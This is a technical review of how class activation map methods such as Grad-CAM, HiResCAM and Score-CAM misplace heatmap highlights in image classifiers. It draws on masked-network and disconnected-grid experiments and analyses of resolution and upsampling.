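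STACK-GEN avoids the seam because Taimeskhanov and colleagues made each image in one piece, by asking ChatGPT and the image generator DALL·E 3 for a photo of one animal stacked on top of another of the same kind. They cropped each result to a square with little background and with the lower animal mostly inside the dead zone. Its ears or back may stick out above the border and affect the score, but the measurement is still sound because it counts only brightness inside the dead zone.

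### How bright the dead zone is

For each picture, Taimeskhanov and colleagues computed a heatmap for the class that the masked network predicted, enlarged it to 224×224 pixels, and calculated

$$\mu(\Lambda) = \frac{\lVert \Lambda_{171:224} \rVert_2}{\lVert \Lambda \rVert_2}$$

Here $\Lambda$ is the enlarged map, $\Lambda_{171:224}$ is its bottom 54 rows, and the norm is the square root of the sum of the squared values. A map scores 0 if it has no brightness in the dead zone and 1 if all its brightness is there. Multiplying the whole map by a constant doesn't change the score.

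The correct score is 0. For comparison, a map that is equally bright everywhere scores $\sqrt{54/224}$, or 0.49, about twice the dead zone's share of the area. The square root makes small shares look large. A score of 0.227 means that the dead zone holds about 5% of the map's sum of squares, compared with 24% for the uniform map.

The scores also convert into a more familiar quantity, the typical brightness of a pixel inside the dead zone relative to one outside it. Dividing each region's sum of squares by its number of rows and taking the square root of the ratio gives

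$$\sqrt{\frac{\mu^2/54}{(1-\mu^2)/170}}$$

The table shows the average scores, multiplied by 100, with their spread across pictures (presumably the standard deviation). The last column is converted from the STACK-MIX average, so it is only a rough guide to a typical map.

| Method | STACK-MIX | STACK-GEN | Relative brightness |
|---|---|---|---|
| HiResCAM | 0.0 ± 0.0 | 0.0 ± 0.0 | 0 |
| Score-CAM | 19.9 ± 10.3 | 18.5 ± 10.6 | 0.36 |
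| Ablation-CAM | 21.0 ± 9.9 | 20.8 ± 9.6 | 0.38 |
| Grad-CAM | 22.7 ± 13.4 | 21.6 ± 11.6 | 0.41 |
| XGrad-CAM | 23.8 ± 9.0 | 22.8 ± 9.0 | 0.43 |
| Grad-CAM++ | 28.8 ± 8.1 | 28.5 ± 7.9 | 0.53 |
| Opti-CAM | 32.7 ± 7.9 | 32.0 ± 7.8 | 0.61 |
| *Uniform map, for comparison* | *49.1* | *49.1* | *1* |
| Eigen-CAM | 51.7 ± 19.7 | 55.8 ± 21.6 | 1.07 |

Grad-CAM makes the dead zone about two-fifths as bright as the rest of the picture. Every other method that applies one weight to a whole channel also highlights the dead zone.

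HiResCAM's zero follows from arithmetic. The gradient is zero in the lower nine rows of the grid, and every pixel of the dead zone takes its colour from those rows, so no picture could have produced another result. The zero is still useful, because HiResCAM uses the same feature maps, gradients and enlargement as Grad-CAM and differs only in skipping the average. The averaging must therefore be what lights up the dead zone in the Grad-CAM maps. (HiResCAM has a different fault here, which is that it also leaves blank a band of the picture that the network can use.)

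Eigen-CAM's map is close to uniform on STACK-MIX and slightly brighter in the dead zone than elsewhere on STACK-GEN. This is unsurprising, because its calculation uses neither the class nor the head. Its scores also vary the most from picture to picture, possibly because the sign of a principal component is arbitrary, as Shahbodaghkhan and colleagues note about such decompositions in general. Software that does not fix the sign can produce an inverted map for some pictures.

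Among the methods that do depend on the class, Opti-CAM has the highest score, meaning it did worst on the dead zone. Taimeskhanov and colleagues had to adjust its settings for their network, and chose them to give a low "average drop", a standard measure of quality based on how much confidence the model loses when only the highlighted region remains visible. Opti-CAM's exact score might change with other settings.

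Grad-CAM++ scores about six points higher than Grad-CAM. This is plausibly because it leaves out the negative gradients, so no channel has a negative weight that could cancel the others over the dead zone. But positive weights alone don't determine the ranking, since Score-CAM's weights are also all positive and only HiResCAM scores lower.

With 100 pictures, the chance error in each average is about a tenth of the spread, or roughly one point for most methods and two for Eigen-CAM. The ten-point gap between Grad-CAM and Opti-CAM is far larger than this error. The gap of about three points between Grad-CAM and Score-CAM is less certain, though it has the same direction in both sets. Only Eigen-CAM's average differs by more than 1.4 points between the two sets. Because the results are so similar and STACK-GEN has no seam, the seam in STACK-MIX cannot be the main cause of the highlights.

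Very different maps can get the same score. A map that is evenly bright above the dead zone scores 22.7 if a faint haze, 41% as bright, covers the whole dead zone. It also scores 22.7 if 17% of the dead zone is as bright as the area above and the rest is dark. A viewer might dismiss the haze but would probably take the bright patch as evidence. Taimeskhanov and colleagues print sample maps with clear highlights on the lower animal, but they don't report how often the brightest point of a map lay in the dead zone.

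### Limits of the experiment

The network cannot use the dead zone, so any brightness there is an error, and the experiment needs no assumptions about what a good heatmap would look like. It shows that the error occurs, but is much weaker as an estimate of how large the error usually is.

The results come from one architecture with the mask in one position. The bottom of a photograph often shows ground or water, so a mask at the top or on one side might give different scores. All the images show animals, and 100 per set is few for ImageNet. Taimeskhanov and colleagues list larger test sets and other architectures, such as ResNets, as future work.

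The pictures also make the fault more likely to appear. An animal of the predicted class in the dead zone activates the same channels that got large weights for the animal above it. If the dead zone held only grass, those channels would probably be less active there and the Grad-CAM map darker. The theorem suggests that the map would not be completely dark, but nobody has measured this in the trained network. However, real photographs often show two animals of one kind, and a viewer who sees both highlighted will naturally, but with this network wrongly, conclude that both counted towards the answer.

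The scores would have been easier to interpret if Taimeskhanov and colleagues had also tested the same pictures with something else in the dead zone, and the same pictures in the unmasked network, which they had already trained. Grad-CAM's score of 22.7 is below the uniform map's 49, but this does not by itself show that the method partly detects the mask, because Grad-CAM might favour the top of these pictures in any network. The top 170 rows of a STACK-MIX picture hold most of a centred photograph, and the bottom 54 hold only the lower edge of another. In random networks, blinding half of the head makes no difference to the rescaled maps on average. If Grad-CAM also scored about 23 in the unmasked network, the same would be true after training, and its maps would contain no sign of the mask.

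### Ordinary networks

People often assume that a region highlighted by Grad-CAM contributed to the classifier's score. The masked network shows that this can be false for a trained, accurate classifier with a fully connected head. The measurements from this network do not carry over to other networks, so they do not show that a fifth of an ordinary Grad-CAM map is wrong.

An unmodified VGG-16 has no dead zone, because its head has weights for every row of the grid. A highlight at the bottom of the picture therefore covers cells that the head can use. Grad-CAM's likely errors here are making a region too bright or too dark, or showing evidence against the class as evidence for it. How serious these errors are depends on how much the gradients within a channel vary from cell to cell. The mask makes them vary extremely by forcing 64% of them to zero, while training without a mask usually leaves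 some weight on every cell.

Blinding the head of a network with global average pooling in this way requires changing the architecture first, so the experiment does not test maps from the layer that feeds the pooling step. Grad-CAM and HiResCAM always agree at that layer, and a comparison of the two can look reassuring for that reason alone. *A Comparison of Malware Image Transformations Using Grad-CAM and Hybrid Learning Models* (2026), which describes classifiers that detect malicious software from images made from program files, compares Grad-CAM with HiResCAM on MobileNetV2, finds the differences negligible, and then uses only Grad-CAM. But MobileNetV2 normally averages each channel before its classifier. If the study kept that design, the two maps had to agree, and their agreement is no evidence about Grad-CAM in networks with other heads.

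The same study predicts larger differences at intermediate layers because the grid is finer there. However, the two methods differ only where the gradient varies within a channel, as it usually does at those layers, so a finer grid alone would not be enough. Taking Grad-CAM maps from an earlier layer to get a sharper picture can therefore bring back the error that pooling rules out at the last layer.

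### Work since 2024

No independent replication appears to have been published by the end of 2026. Taimeskhanov, Sicre and Garreau presented the work again in 2025 at IJCAI, a large artificial intelligence conference, in a track for award-winning papers from other meetings. *CAM-Based Methods Can See through Walls (Extended Abstract)* has the same network, pictures and scores as the 2024 paper, so it adds no new evidence. The code and both sets of pictures are public, so other researchers could repeat the measurements or move the mask.

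Taimeskhanov and colleagues hoped that their masked network and pictures would become a standard check for heatmaps. As of August 2026, this does not seem to have happened. Eshghi and colleagues' review of the evaluation measures in use lists no test with a region that the model cannot use. Shahbodaghkhan and colleagues, whose proof about averaged gradients comes closest to extending the theory, tested their method on brain scans and ordinary photographs but did not use a masked network.

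The test rests on the principle that a region with no influence on the score should get no brightness. In the theory of feature attribution, which studies how to divide a model's output among its inputs, this principle is an axiom called sensitivity, which requires an input's attribution to be zero if changing the input never changes the output. Two of the test's three authors have since argued, in *Feature Attribution from First Principles* (Taimeskhanov and Garreau, 2025), that sensitivity is too restrictive when combined with completeness, another common axiom, which requires the attributions to add up to the difference between the output and a baseline output. If one also assumes linearity (the attribution for a sum of two models is the sum of their attributions), every method that satisfies all three axioms is close to multiplying each input by its gradient, provided that the model is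 smooth and nearly linear. Taimeskhanov and Garreau therefore keep only linearity and build attributions up from very simple models.

One of the methods they recover in this way, the partial dependence plot, does not satisfy sensitivity. It gives each input the model's average output over all values of the other inputs. If an input has no influence, that average is the same whatever the input's value, but it is usually not zero. A method can therefore have a sound definition and still give a dead region a value above zero. A reader of a partial dependence plot can still recognise an input without influence, because its curve is flat. The dead-zone test still applies to Grad-CAM because its brightness in the dead zone rises and falls with the picture, just as it does over the parts that the network uses.

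## Image grids with disconnected classifiers

In the masked VGG-16, the cells over the dead zone were still connected to the rest of the picture. Even the bottom row of cells has receptive fields that start at pixel row 119, so they overlap the area the network can use, which extends down to row 170. Grad-CAM highlighted the dead zone because it averaged the gradients, but some of what it highlighted there may have leaked in from the upper animal. An earlier experiment rules out such leakage by keeping the images separate inside the network. Rao, Böhle and Schiele introduced it in *Towards Better Understanding Attribution Methods* (2022), using VGG11 and ResNet18. Their *Better Understanding Differences in Attribution Methods via Systematic Evaluations* (2023) extended it to seven networks, with the main results from VGG19 and ResNet152.

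### The ordinary grid test

The experiment modifies an existing test, the Grid Pointing Game (GridPG), from Böhle, Fritz and Schiele's *Convolutional Dynamic Alignment Networks for Interpretable Classifications* (2021). GridPG joins four images of four different classes into a 2×2 grid and computes a heatmap for one of the classes. The score is the share of the map's positive values that falls in the quarter with that class:

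$$L = \frac{\sum_{p\,\in\,\text{correct quarter}} A^+(p)}{\sum_{p\,\in\,\text{whole grid}} A^+(p)}$$

Here $A^+(p)$ is the value of the heatmap at pixel $p$, with negative values counted as zero. A perfect map scores 1, and a map that is equally bright everywhere scores 0.25.

GridPG counts the whole quarter as correct, so a network's use of context around the object doesn't lower the score, as it would if only a box around the object counted. The test uses only images that the network classifies with high confidence when shown alone (at least 0.99 in Rao and colleagues' experiments). Such an image should contain strong evidence for its own class and little for the other three classes in the grid.

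The other three images can still affect the score, even though they contain little evidence for the class. The convolutions run over the whole joined picture of 448×448 pixels, and the network then combines class scores from across it. VGG19's head, for example, takes a 7×7 grid from each channel, but the joined picture produces a 14×14 grid. The head slides over this larger grid and produces a class score at each of 64 positions, and the network pools these scores into one. The head covers a single image at only four of those positions.

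Rao and colleagues show a grid with two species of dog in opposite corners. They mapped the score for the first species with Occlusion, a method that covers one small patch of the image at a time and records how the score changes. The map highlighted both dogs, so the second dog was contributing to the score for the first. A Grad-CAM map that highlighted both dogs would lose points on GridPG, even though it might be faithful. A low GridPG score can therefore result from either a wrong map or a network that used another quarter of the grid, and the score alone isn't enough to distinguish them.

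### Four images, four classifiers

Rao and colleagues removed this ambiguity with a setting they call DiFull, for "fully disconnect". Each image passes through the convolutional layers separately, and a separate copy of the pretrained head turns its feature maps into class scores. The four sets of feature maps are then arranged in a grid, and the heatmap covers all of them. The top-left classifier has zero weight for every cell in the other three quarters, and no convolution mixes the images, so the other three images cannot affect the top-left score.

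Painting the other images black would not stop their areas of the grid from affecting the network's output, because the shape and position of a black patch can affect it. Unlike the masked VGG-16, DiFull needs no retraining, so it works with the published weights of an ordinary network.

A third setting, DiPart, disconnects the images only partially. It gives each quarter its own classifier but runs the convolutions over the whole grid.

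| Setting | Convolutions run over | Classifier | Images that can affect the top-left score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GridPG | The whole grid | One for the whole grid | All four |
| DiPart | The whole grid | One per quarter | The top-left image, and others within its cells' receptive fields |
| DiFull | Each image separately | One per quarter | The top-left image only |

In DiFull and DiPart, the top-left and bottom-right images are different photographs of the same class. A method that finds features of the class will highlight both, although only one is connected to the classifier being explained. A map that highlights the two images equally and nothing else scores 0.5.

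Rao and colleagues computed 2,000 maps per method in each setting. For GridPG, they made 500 grids and scored all four quarters. For DiFull and DiPart, they made 1,000 grids and scored only the two corners with the repeated class.

### Why a ResNet is no longer protected

In an ordinary ResNet152, global average pooling makes Grad-CAM's average exact at the last layer. This is no longer true in DiFull, because each classifier averages over only its own quarter of the grid.

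Each image gives a 7×7 grid, so the four together have 196 cells per channel. Let $w_k$ be the head's weight from channel $k$ to the repeated class. For the top-left score, the gradient is $w_k/49$ in the 49 top-left cells and zero in the other 147. Grad-CAM's weight for the channel is then

$$\alpha_k = \frac{1}{196}\left(49\times\frac{w_k}{49} + 147\times 0\right) = \frac{w_k}{196}$$

In GridPG, where one classifier averages over all 196 cells, the gradient is $w_k/196$ everywhere and the weight is again $w_k/196$. Grad-CAM therefore uses the same weights whether or not the images are connected. The two maps of a grid differ only because the convolutions in GridPG mix neighbouring images. A highlight on the bottom-right image is an exact share of the score in GridPG, but nearly the same highlight is false in DiFull because the classifier is not connected to that image.

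The weights are also the same for the bottom-right classifier, because it is a copy of the same head and the class is the same, so Grad-CAM produces the same map for both corners. If 60% of that map's brightness is in the top-left quarter, at most 40% can be in the bottom-right, and the two scores average at most 0.5. Grad-CAM at the last layer of a ResNet152 therefore can't average above 0.5 on DiFull, however well the feature maps pick out the class. The limit doesn't strictly apply to VGG19, whose max pooling and fully connected layers make the gradients depend on the photograph.

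### How the methods did

At the last layer, Grad-CAM, Grad-CAM++, Ablation-CAM and Score-CAM all scored lower on DiFull than on GridPG because they highlighted both copies of the repeated class. All four methods apply one weight to each channel as a whole. Rao and colleagues present the scores as box plots without printing the values, so it is easier to tell which methods fail than how badly.

The score drops mostly because DiFull repeats a class in the grid and GridPG doesn't. With four different classes, Grad-CAM on ResNet152 would probably score about as well on DiFull as on GridPG, since its weights would be the same in both. It still wouldn't account for the disconnection, but the other images would have few features of the class for it to highlight.

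To avoid relying on a few chosen pictures, Rao and colleagues also sorted the maps for the top-left corner by score and averaged them in six bands, from the best 2% to the worst 2%. For VGG19, the averaged maps from the channel-weighted methods concentrated on the top-left and bottom-right corners, particularly in the better bands. These methods therefore normally highlighted the second copy, even when they scored relatively well.

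Layer-CAM, which weights each cell separately, left the second copy dark, as did the methods that work directly with gradients. These include IxG ("input times gradient"), which multiplies each value by its own gradient, and Integrated Gradients, which uses gradients collected along a path from a blank input to the actual one. Their scores are near-perfect because the setup makes every gradient outside the correct quarter zero. They lose a little at some layers because enlarging the map spreads some brightness across the border between images.

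IxG gives the cleanest comparison with Grad-CAM. When it is applied to the last feature maps and summed over the channels, it has the same formula as HiResCAM, so it differs from Grad-CAM only in not averaging the gradients over each feature map. IxG and Grad-CAM did about equally well on GridPG, but on DiFull only Grad-CAM highlighted the second copy. Nothing from the top-left image can reach the cells over the bottom-right one in this network, so a channel-wide weight is enough to cause the highlight without contextual leakage.

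Among other kinds of methods, occlusion did well because covering part of a disconnected image doesn't change the score. RISE covers the picture with random masks and weights each mask by its effect on the classifier's confidence. It localised well for only about half of the images and gave noisy maps for the rest. A pixel in a disconnected image gets credit whenever the same mask leaves it visible along with useful pixels in the top-left. Rao and colleagues used 1,000 masks per map, and some trials with 6,000 gave similar results. RISE has no channel weights, so a highlight in a disconnected image can have causes other than channel weighting.

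Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) divides the class score among the units of each layer, working backwards to the image. It also did well on DiFull, but Rao and colleagues made it fail by inserting a layer with two extra units. One unit sums the activity from the disconnected images, and the other holds the negative of that sum. The two cancel, so the network gives the same scores as before. But the LRP rule they had used for the convolutional layers passes credit only through positive contributions. When they applied it to the new layer, it left out the negative unit and gave nearly all the credit to the disconnected images. LRP's good result on DiFull therefore depends on how the network is written as well as on what it computes.

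### Partly disconnected images

DiPart is somewhat closer to a normal network than DiFull, which is artificial. Its top-left classifier still uses only the cells over its own image, but those cells can contain information from the neighbouring images.

In VGG19, the receptive field of a cell at the last convolution extends 118 pixels beyond its patch in every direction, so more than half the width of a neighbouring image can affect the top-left score. The bottom-right image touches the top-left one only at a corner, so about 72% of it remains a dead zone. In the much deeper ResNet152, receptive fields can span the whole grid, so a highlight on the second copy in DiPart can't be strictly proven wrong.

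The results were still very similar to those on DiFull. The channel-weighted methods again highlighted both copies. The gradient methods and Layer-CAM changed the most, mainly when Rao and colleagues applied them to the input pixels, but even then they highlighted only a narrow band around the top-left image. Pixels near the border can affect the score in DiPart, so those highlights are not errors. The narrow band suggests that the more distant pixels in a VGG19 receptive field have little influence. It also makes it unlikely that the classifier was using the second copy that Grad-CAM highlighted.

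### How far the result carries

The same pattern appeared in all seven networks, which include ResNeXt, Wide ResNet and GoogLeNet as well as the VGGs and ResNets. It also appeared in 2×2 and 3×3 grids of the much smaller CIFAR10 images. The ImageNet results are based on 2,000 maps per method in each setting, compared with 200 test pictures for the masked VGG-16. This evidence came from a different research group, two years before the masked VGG-16 results.

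The experiment doesn't show how often Grad-CAM misleads people about ordinary photographs, because few people would run four separate classifiers on one picture, and repeating the class makes the error as visible as possible. Rao and colleagues suggest that the fault could matter in practice when a model has learned to use one fixed region of the image, as a network with fully connected layers can.

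A good DiFull score does not guarantee that a map is faithful. The test counts any brightness in the correct quarter as correct, so a map that highlighted only an irrelevant patch of sky there would score 1. Rao and colleagues call DiFull "a coarse sanity check", which any faithful method must pass.

*How to Probe* (2025) and *A Search Worth a Billion Pixels* (2026) still measure heatmaps with the ordinary grid score, GridPG. *Does Explainability Transfer?* (2026) compares 13 methods on eight networks, including vision transformers, a newer type of network that Rao and colleagues left for future work. Its main measure of localisation is the share of the heatmap that falls inside the object's outline. Like GridPG, this measure cannot prove a heatmap wrong, because no part of the picture is disconnected from the class score.

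## What coarse resolution explains and what it does not

Coarse resolution is the simplest explanation for a highlight in the wrong place. Blur from a coarse grid does shift highlights, but the size of the grid cells limits the shift to a short distance.

### How far blur can reach

A heatmap starts with one value per cell, so evidence in one corner of a cell lights up the whole cell. Bilinear enlargement then spreads that value further. Along one axis, a cell of width $s$ centred at $c$ contributes to the pixel at $x$ with weight

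$$w(x) = \max\left(0,\; 1 - \frac{|x-c|}{s}\right)$$

Along each axis, the weight is 1 at the cell's centre, 1/2 at its border and 0 at the centre of the next cell. Three quarters of the total weight along each axis falls inside the cell. In two dimensions, the weights for the two axes multiply, so 9/16 (about 56%) of an isolated bright cell's total brightness falls on its own patch and the other 44% falls on the surrounding pixels.

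Blur can therefore extend a highlight half a cell past the border of a bright cell. If the evidence was at the opposite edge of that cell, the farthest highlighted pixel is one and a half cells from the evidence, measured along a row or column.

| Grid over 224 pixels | Cell width | Spread past the cell's border | Greatest distance from the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7×7 | 32 pixels | 16 pixels | 48 pixels |
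| 14×14 | 16 pixels | 8 pixels | 24 pixels |
| 28×28 | 8 pixels | 4 pixels | 12 pixels |
| 56×56 | 4 pixels | 2 pixels | 6 pixels |

Halving the cell width halves the error. These limits assume that each cell describes the patch beneath it, so they cover blur alone.

In the grids of disconnected images that Rao and colleagues used, Grad-CAM highlighted the object in the bottom-right image. Blur from the top-left image cannot explain this. With ResNet152, enlarging the map spreads brightness 16 pixels across the border between two images, so the blur can reach only a 16×16-pixel corner of the bottom-right image, about 0.5% of its area.

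### The gap in the masked network

The same arithmetic applies to the masked VGG-16, whose head uses only the top five rows of a 14×14 grid. The fifth row of cells covers pixel rows 65 to 80, and the centre of the sixth lies between pixel rows 88 and 89, so enlargement spreads the values of the used cells only as far as pixel row 88. The dead zone begins at row 171, which leaves a gap of 82 pixel rows, or about five cells. The highlight in the dead zone was therefore in the small map before enlargement.

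HiResCAM provides a control because it uses the same grid and enlargement but left the dead zone dark. Taimeskhanov and colleagues note that its enlarged map is blank from row 89 down, which is where blur should end according to the calculation. The blank area is 61% of the picture and includes the 82-row band, whose pixels can affect the score. Leaving that band blank is an error that coarseness doesn't explain either, since the band is several cells high.

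### Targets smaller than a cell

Coarse resolution matters most when the evidence is small. A target that covers a fraction $\rho$ of the image occupies about $\rho N$ cells of an $N$-cell grid. In the brain scans that Shahbodaghkhan and colleagues used, pituitary tumours covered 1.41% of the image on average, or 0.90 of a cell on an 8×8 grid. The brightest point of an enlarged map lies at the centre of a cell, and a tumour that small can easily fall between centres.

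Grad-CAM's brightest point fell inside the pituitary tumour in 1.3% of scans, about as often as a random point would. HiResCAM's did in 5.7%, so better weights helped only a little. For meningiomas, which occupied about three cells of the map's grid, the rates were 46.9% for Grad-CAM and 55.7% for HiResCAM.

Shahbodaghkhan and colleagues propose that a target should span at least four cells, two in each direction, before one relies on the last layer alone. Their geometric argument doesn't require a target that large, because any stretch one cell long already contains a cell's centre. Their measurements on ordinary photographs support the proposal better. Adding a finer layer to their method improved all three measures of localisation for small objects but worsened two of the three for larger ones. The change occurred at an object size between 3.3 and 4.5 cells.

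The number of cells a tumour occupies doesn't fully explain how often Grad-CAM's brightest point falls inside it. Gliomas, another kind of brain tumour, occupied 2.5 cells on average, nearly as many as meningiomas, but the brightest point fell inside them in only 9.4% of scans. Shahbodaghkhan and colleagues suggest that the classifier may use the swelling around a glioma, which lies outside the annotated outline. If so, some of these maps correctly showed what the classifier used, and a finer grid would only show the swelling more clearly.

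### Taking the map from a finer layer

If coarseness were the main fault, maps from earlier layers, which have finer grids, should be better. Rao and colleagues tested this by applying each method at the input, at a middle layer and at the last convolutional layer, and then at depths throughout seven networks. At a middle layer, they treated everything before it as fixed preprocessing and calculated the weights and the map there. The middle layers they chose in VGG19 and ResNet152 have grid cells 8 pixels wide, while the cells at the last convolutional layer are 16 pixels wide in VGG19 and 32 in ResNet152.

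Grad-CAM localised poorly except near the last layer. At VGG19's input, where each cell of the map is a single pixel, Grad-CAM and most of the other channel-weighted methods typically did worse than a uniform map on the ordinary grid of four connected images.

At the input layer, the only channels are the red, green and blue values of the picture, so Grad-CAM computes only three weights. The resulting map is a weighted mix of the three colours, like a black-and-white copy of the whole picture, with negative values set to zero. No set of three weights can single out the image that contains the class. Rao and colleagues found that these maps highlighted edges in all four images, whatever their classes.

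The next layers have more channels, but their filters respond to edges and textures that occur almost everywhere. Near the end of the network, a filter may respond to a dog's ear, so its feature map is dark everywhere else. The feature maps mostly determine where a Grad-CAM map is bright, while the weights only set how much each channel contributes. Using an earlier layer gives a finer grid but loses the selective feature maps that the method depends on.

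Layer-CAM, which weights each cell separately, behaved differently. On disconnected images it was nearly perfect at every layer, including the finest. But when the images were connected, its map at the input was weak and noisy. The other gradient methods' maps were also weak and noisy there, with positive values almost as likely to fall outside the correct image as inside it. *Region-CAM* (2025) also warns that noise in maps from shallow layers can put highlights in the wrong place.

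Rao and colleagues then reduced the noise in VGG19's input-layer Integrated Gradients maps by smoothing them with a Gaussian, a bell-shaped blur, that was 257 pixels wide and had a standard deviation of about 64 pixels. This blur is wider than the one that bilinear enlargement produces, but the smoothed maps localised better on the connected grid than Grad-CAM's last-layer maps, so a blurrier map can be better placed than a sharper one. On disconnected images, smoothing slightly reduced accuracy because some brightness leaked across the borders.

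In 2026, Shahbodaghkhan and colleagues tested whether a finer layer helps a method with channel-wide weights. On the brain scans, they merged maps from an 8×8 and a 30×30 layer, using the same rule for two methods. SVD-Grad-CAM gives each channel one weight, while their own method, SVD-Fusion CAM, gives each cell its own weight based on the strongest patterns in the gradients.

| Weights | Grids | Brightest point inside the tumour | Brightness in the tumour relative to a uniform map |
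|---|---|---|---|
| One per channel | 8×8 | 20.5% | 1.63 |
| One per channel | 8×8 and 30×30 | 18.7% | 1.47 |
| One per cell | 8×8 | 25.8% | 2.19 |
| One per cell | 8×8 and 30×30 | 43.3% | 2.31 |

Although the finer layer made the channel-weighted maps slightly worse, the peaks of the cell-weighted maps were much better placed. Both columns measure agreement with the tumour's outline, which is imperfect evidence of what the classifier used. But the network, scans and merging rule were the same in all four rows, so the extra resolution didn't help by itself.

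### Sharper ways to enlarge a map

Other researchers have kept the last layer and tried to find better ways to enlarge its map. Eshghi and colleagues review several of these methods, including Augmented Grad-CAM, which combines maps from transformed copies of the same picture, and F-CAM, which trains an additional network to draw the map at full size. They warn that high resolution can amplify noise and that a sharp-looking map can still be unfaithful.

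Kim, Koo and colleagues objected in *Extending Class Activation Mapping Using Gaussian Receptive Field* (2020) that bilinear enlargement ignores how many pixels a cell responds to. They measured the gradient of VGG-16's last feature maps with respect to the image's pixels and averaged it over many images. The result closely fitted a Gaussian with a standard deviation of 32 to 33 pixels, about two cells of the 14×14 grid. Their method spreads each cell's value over the image using this Gaussian.

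They then masked the half of each image where the map was dimmest and measured how much confidence VGG-16 lost. With Grad-CAM's weights, Gaussian enlargement reduced the average loss from 47.9% to 43.6%. With a separate gradient for each cell, as in HiResCAM but without clipping, Gaussian enlargement reduced it from 79.2% to 39.9%. The 79.2% loss is probably so high because VGG-16's last pooling step leaves most cells with no gradient, which makes the unsmoothed map speckled.

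Gaussian enlargement smooths a map without making it sharper. It accounts for a cell's content coming from a wide area, but it uses the same average shape for every cell and every picture, so it can't locate a particular cell's content. If the masked VGG-16 had receptive fields of this width, the method would fill in much of HiResCAM's blank band. It would also leave a faint trace in the dead zone, because a Gaussian never reaches zero. The true receptive field of a cell in the fifth row stops at pixel row 170, but at row 171 the Gaussian would still have about 1% of its central weight. Grad-CAM's false values in the lower cells would remain, spread over a larger area.

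*FeatUp* (2024) enlarges the feature maps before they are turned into a heatmap. It runs the network on slightly shifted, cropped and flipped copies of a picture, each of which gives slightly different coarse features. It then learns detailed features that, when shrunk, reproduce all the coarse ones. One version blends nearby features, giving more weight to pixels that look alike, so that the result follows the edges in the picture. Another gives crisper results but has to train a small network for each picture.

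*FeatUp* tested class activation maps on 2,000 ImageNet photographs, using a vision transformer with a 14×14 grid enlarged to 224×224. The average drop in confidence, where lower is better, was 10.2 with bilinear enlargement, 9.8 with the blending version and 8.8 with the version fitted to each picture. Running the network on larger images instead gave 13.7. Another common way to get a finer grid is to move a convolutional network's last filters in smaller steps, but *FeatUp* points out that this still gives blurry features because the receptive fields remain large.

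A short calculation shows why sharpening can't correct the weights. Let $K_{pq}$ be the share that pixel $p$ takes from cell $q$. In the blending version of *FeatUp*, these shares depend on the photograph, are never negative and add up to 1 for each pixel. Enlarging the feature maps and then applying the channel weights $\alpha_k$ gives

$$\sum_k \alpha_k \sum_q K_{pq} A^k_q \;=\; \sum_q K_{pq} \sum_k \alpha_k A^k_q \;=\; \sum_q K_{pq} L_q$$

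where $L_q$ is the coarse map's value before clipping. Each pixel of the sharp map is therefore an average of nearby values in the coarse map. If all the cells around an animal in the dead zone are falsely bright, the animal stays bright, perhaps now with a crisp outline. The version fitted to each picture isn't a fixed blend, but its features have to reproduce the coarse ones when shrunk, so it can't simply remove a bright area either.

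Later methods have made this kind of enlargement sharper or easier to use. *LoftUp* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) trained an enlarger using object outlines that do not depend on any class. *AnyUp* (Wimmer, Truong and colleagues, 2025) and *NAF* (Chambon, Couairon and colleagues, 2025) removed the need to train a new enlarger for each network. *Upsample Anything* (2025) reports that methods trained on a dataset can still do worse on unfamiliar networks and images. *PixelUp* (2026) also works with many networks, and reports that *FeatUp*'s blending version tends to over-smooth the inside of regions.

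These methods are useful for finding the edges of objects, as in segmentation. In an explanation, a sharp edge shows where an object ends, but not whether the classifier used it. An enlarger that works from the photograph and the feature maps receives no information about which cells a particular head uses.

### Telling blur from the other errors

Distance from the evidence is the easiest thing to check. On a 7×7 grid, blur can't explain a highlight more than 48 pixels from anything the model used. A separate bright spot is also less likely to come from blur than a wide glow is, because bilinear enlargement never creates a new peak between cells. Displaying the small map as plain blocks shows the cells' actual values without the glow.

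| Check | Blur | Unused cell | Leaked content |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance from the evidence | Up to one and a half cells | Any distance | As far as the receptive field reaches, plus blur |
| Multiply each cell by its own gradient | The glow remains | The highlight disappears | The highlight can remain |
| Replace the evidence elsewhere in the picture | The glow changes with the evidence | The cell's feature values can stay the same | The cell's feature values change |

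The errors can occur together, for example when an unused cell contains leaked content and enlarging the map spreads that cell's value. Replacing evidence can also change a cell's gradient, so the last check should compare the feature values before weighting.

At the last layer of an ordinary ResNet, HiResCAM and Grad-CAM always produce the same map, so the gradient check is uninformative. But the model uses every highlighted cell in that layer, so if a highlight lies several cells from the object, either the model used the surroundings or the cell's content came from elsewhere in the image.

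## Information that crosses the image before the map is made

A class activation map can correctly measure how much each cell in the last feature maps contributes to the class score and still highlight pixels the model did not use, because earlier layers can move information across the image.

### A correct map over the wrong pixel

Take an image with a single row of four pixels and a network with one channel of four cells. The network's only filter is five pixels wide, with a weight of 5 at its left end and 0 everywhere else. Each cell therefore holds five times the value of the pixel two places to its left, and the cell at position 3 holds five times pixel 1. (Pixels beyond the edge of the image count as zero.) The head adds up the cells to get the score:

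$$x = (2,\,0,\,1,\,0) \;\longrightarrow\; A = (0,\,0,\,10,\,0) \;\longrightarrow\; y = 10$$

Every cell has a gradient of 1, so CAM, Grad-CAM and HiResCAM all produce the same map: 0, 0, 10, 0. The map correctly shows that the third cell supplied the whole score, but when software draws it over the image, the highlight falls on pixel 3. Raising pixel 3 from 1 to 100 leaves the score at 10, while raising pixel 1 from 2 to 3 increases it to 15. The weights are already right, so the error comes from assuming that a cell describes the pixels beneath it.

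The response still moves with the content of the image, as it does in any convolutional network, but it stays two places away from the bright pixel. If the 2 moves from pixel 1 to pixel 2, the 10 moves from cell 3 to cell 4.

Mucsányi and colleagues describe a clear example of this effect in DeepLab, a segmentation network. DeepLab has filters that skip over some pixels, which gives its cells receptive fields with a checkerboard-like pattern. Its class activation maps also show a checkerboard, even when the object is in one place.

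### How far convolutions carry information

Some pixels in a cell's receptive field influence it more than others. With three layers of filters, each three pixels wide with equal weights, seven pixels along one axis can affect a cell in the last layer. The middle pixel reaches it by seven paths, the pixels on either side by six each, the next pair by three each and the outermost pair by one each.

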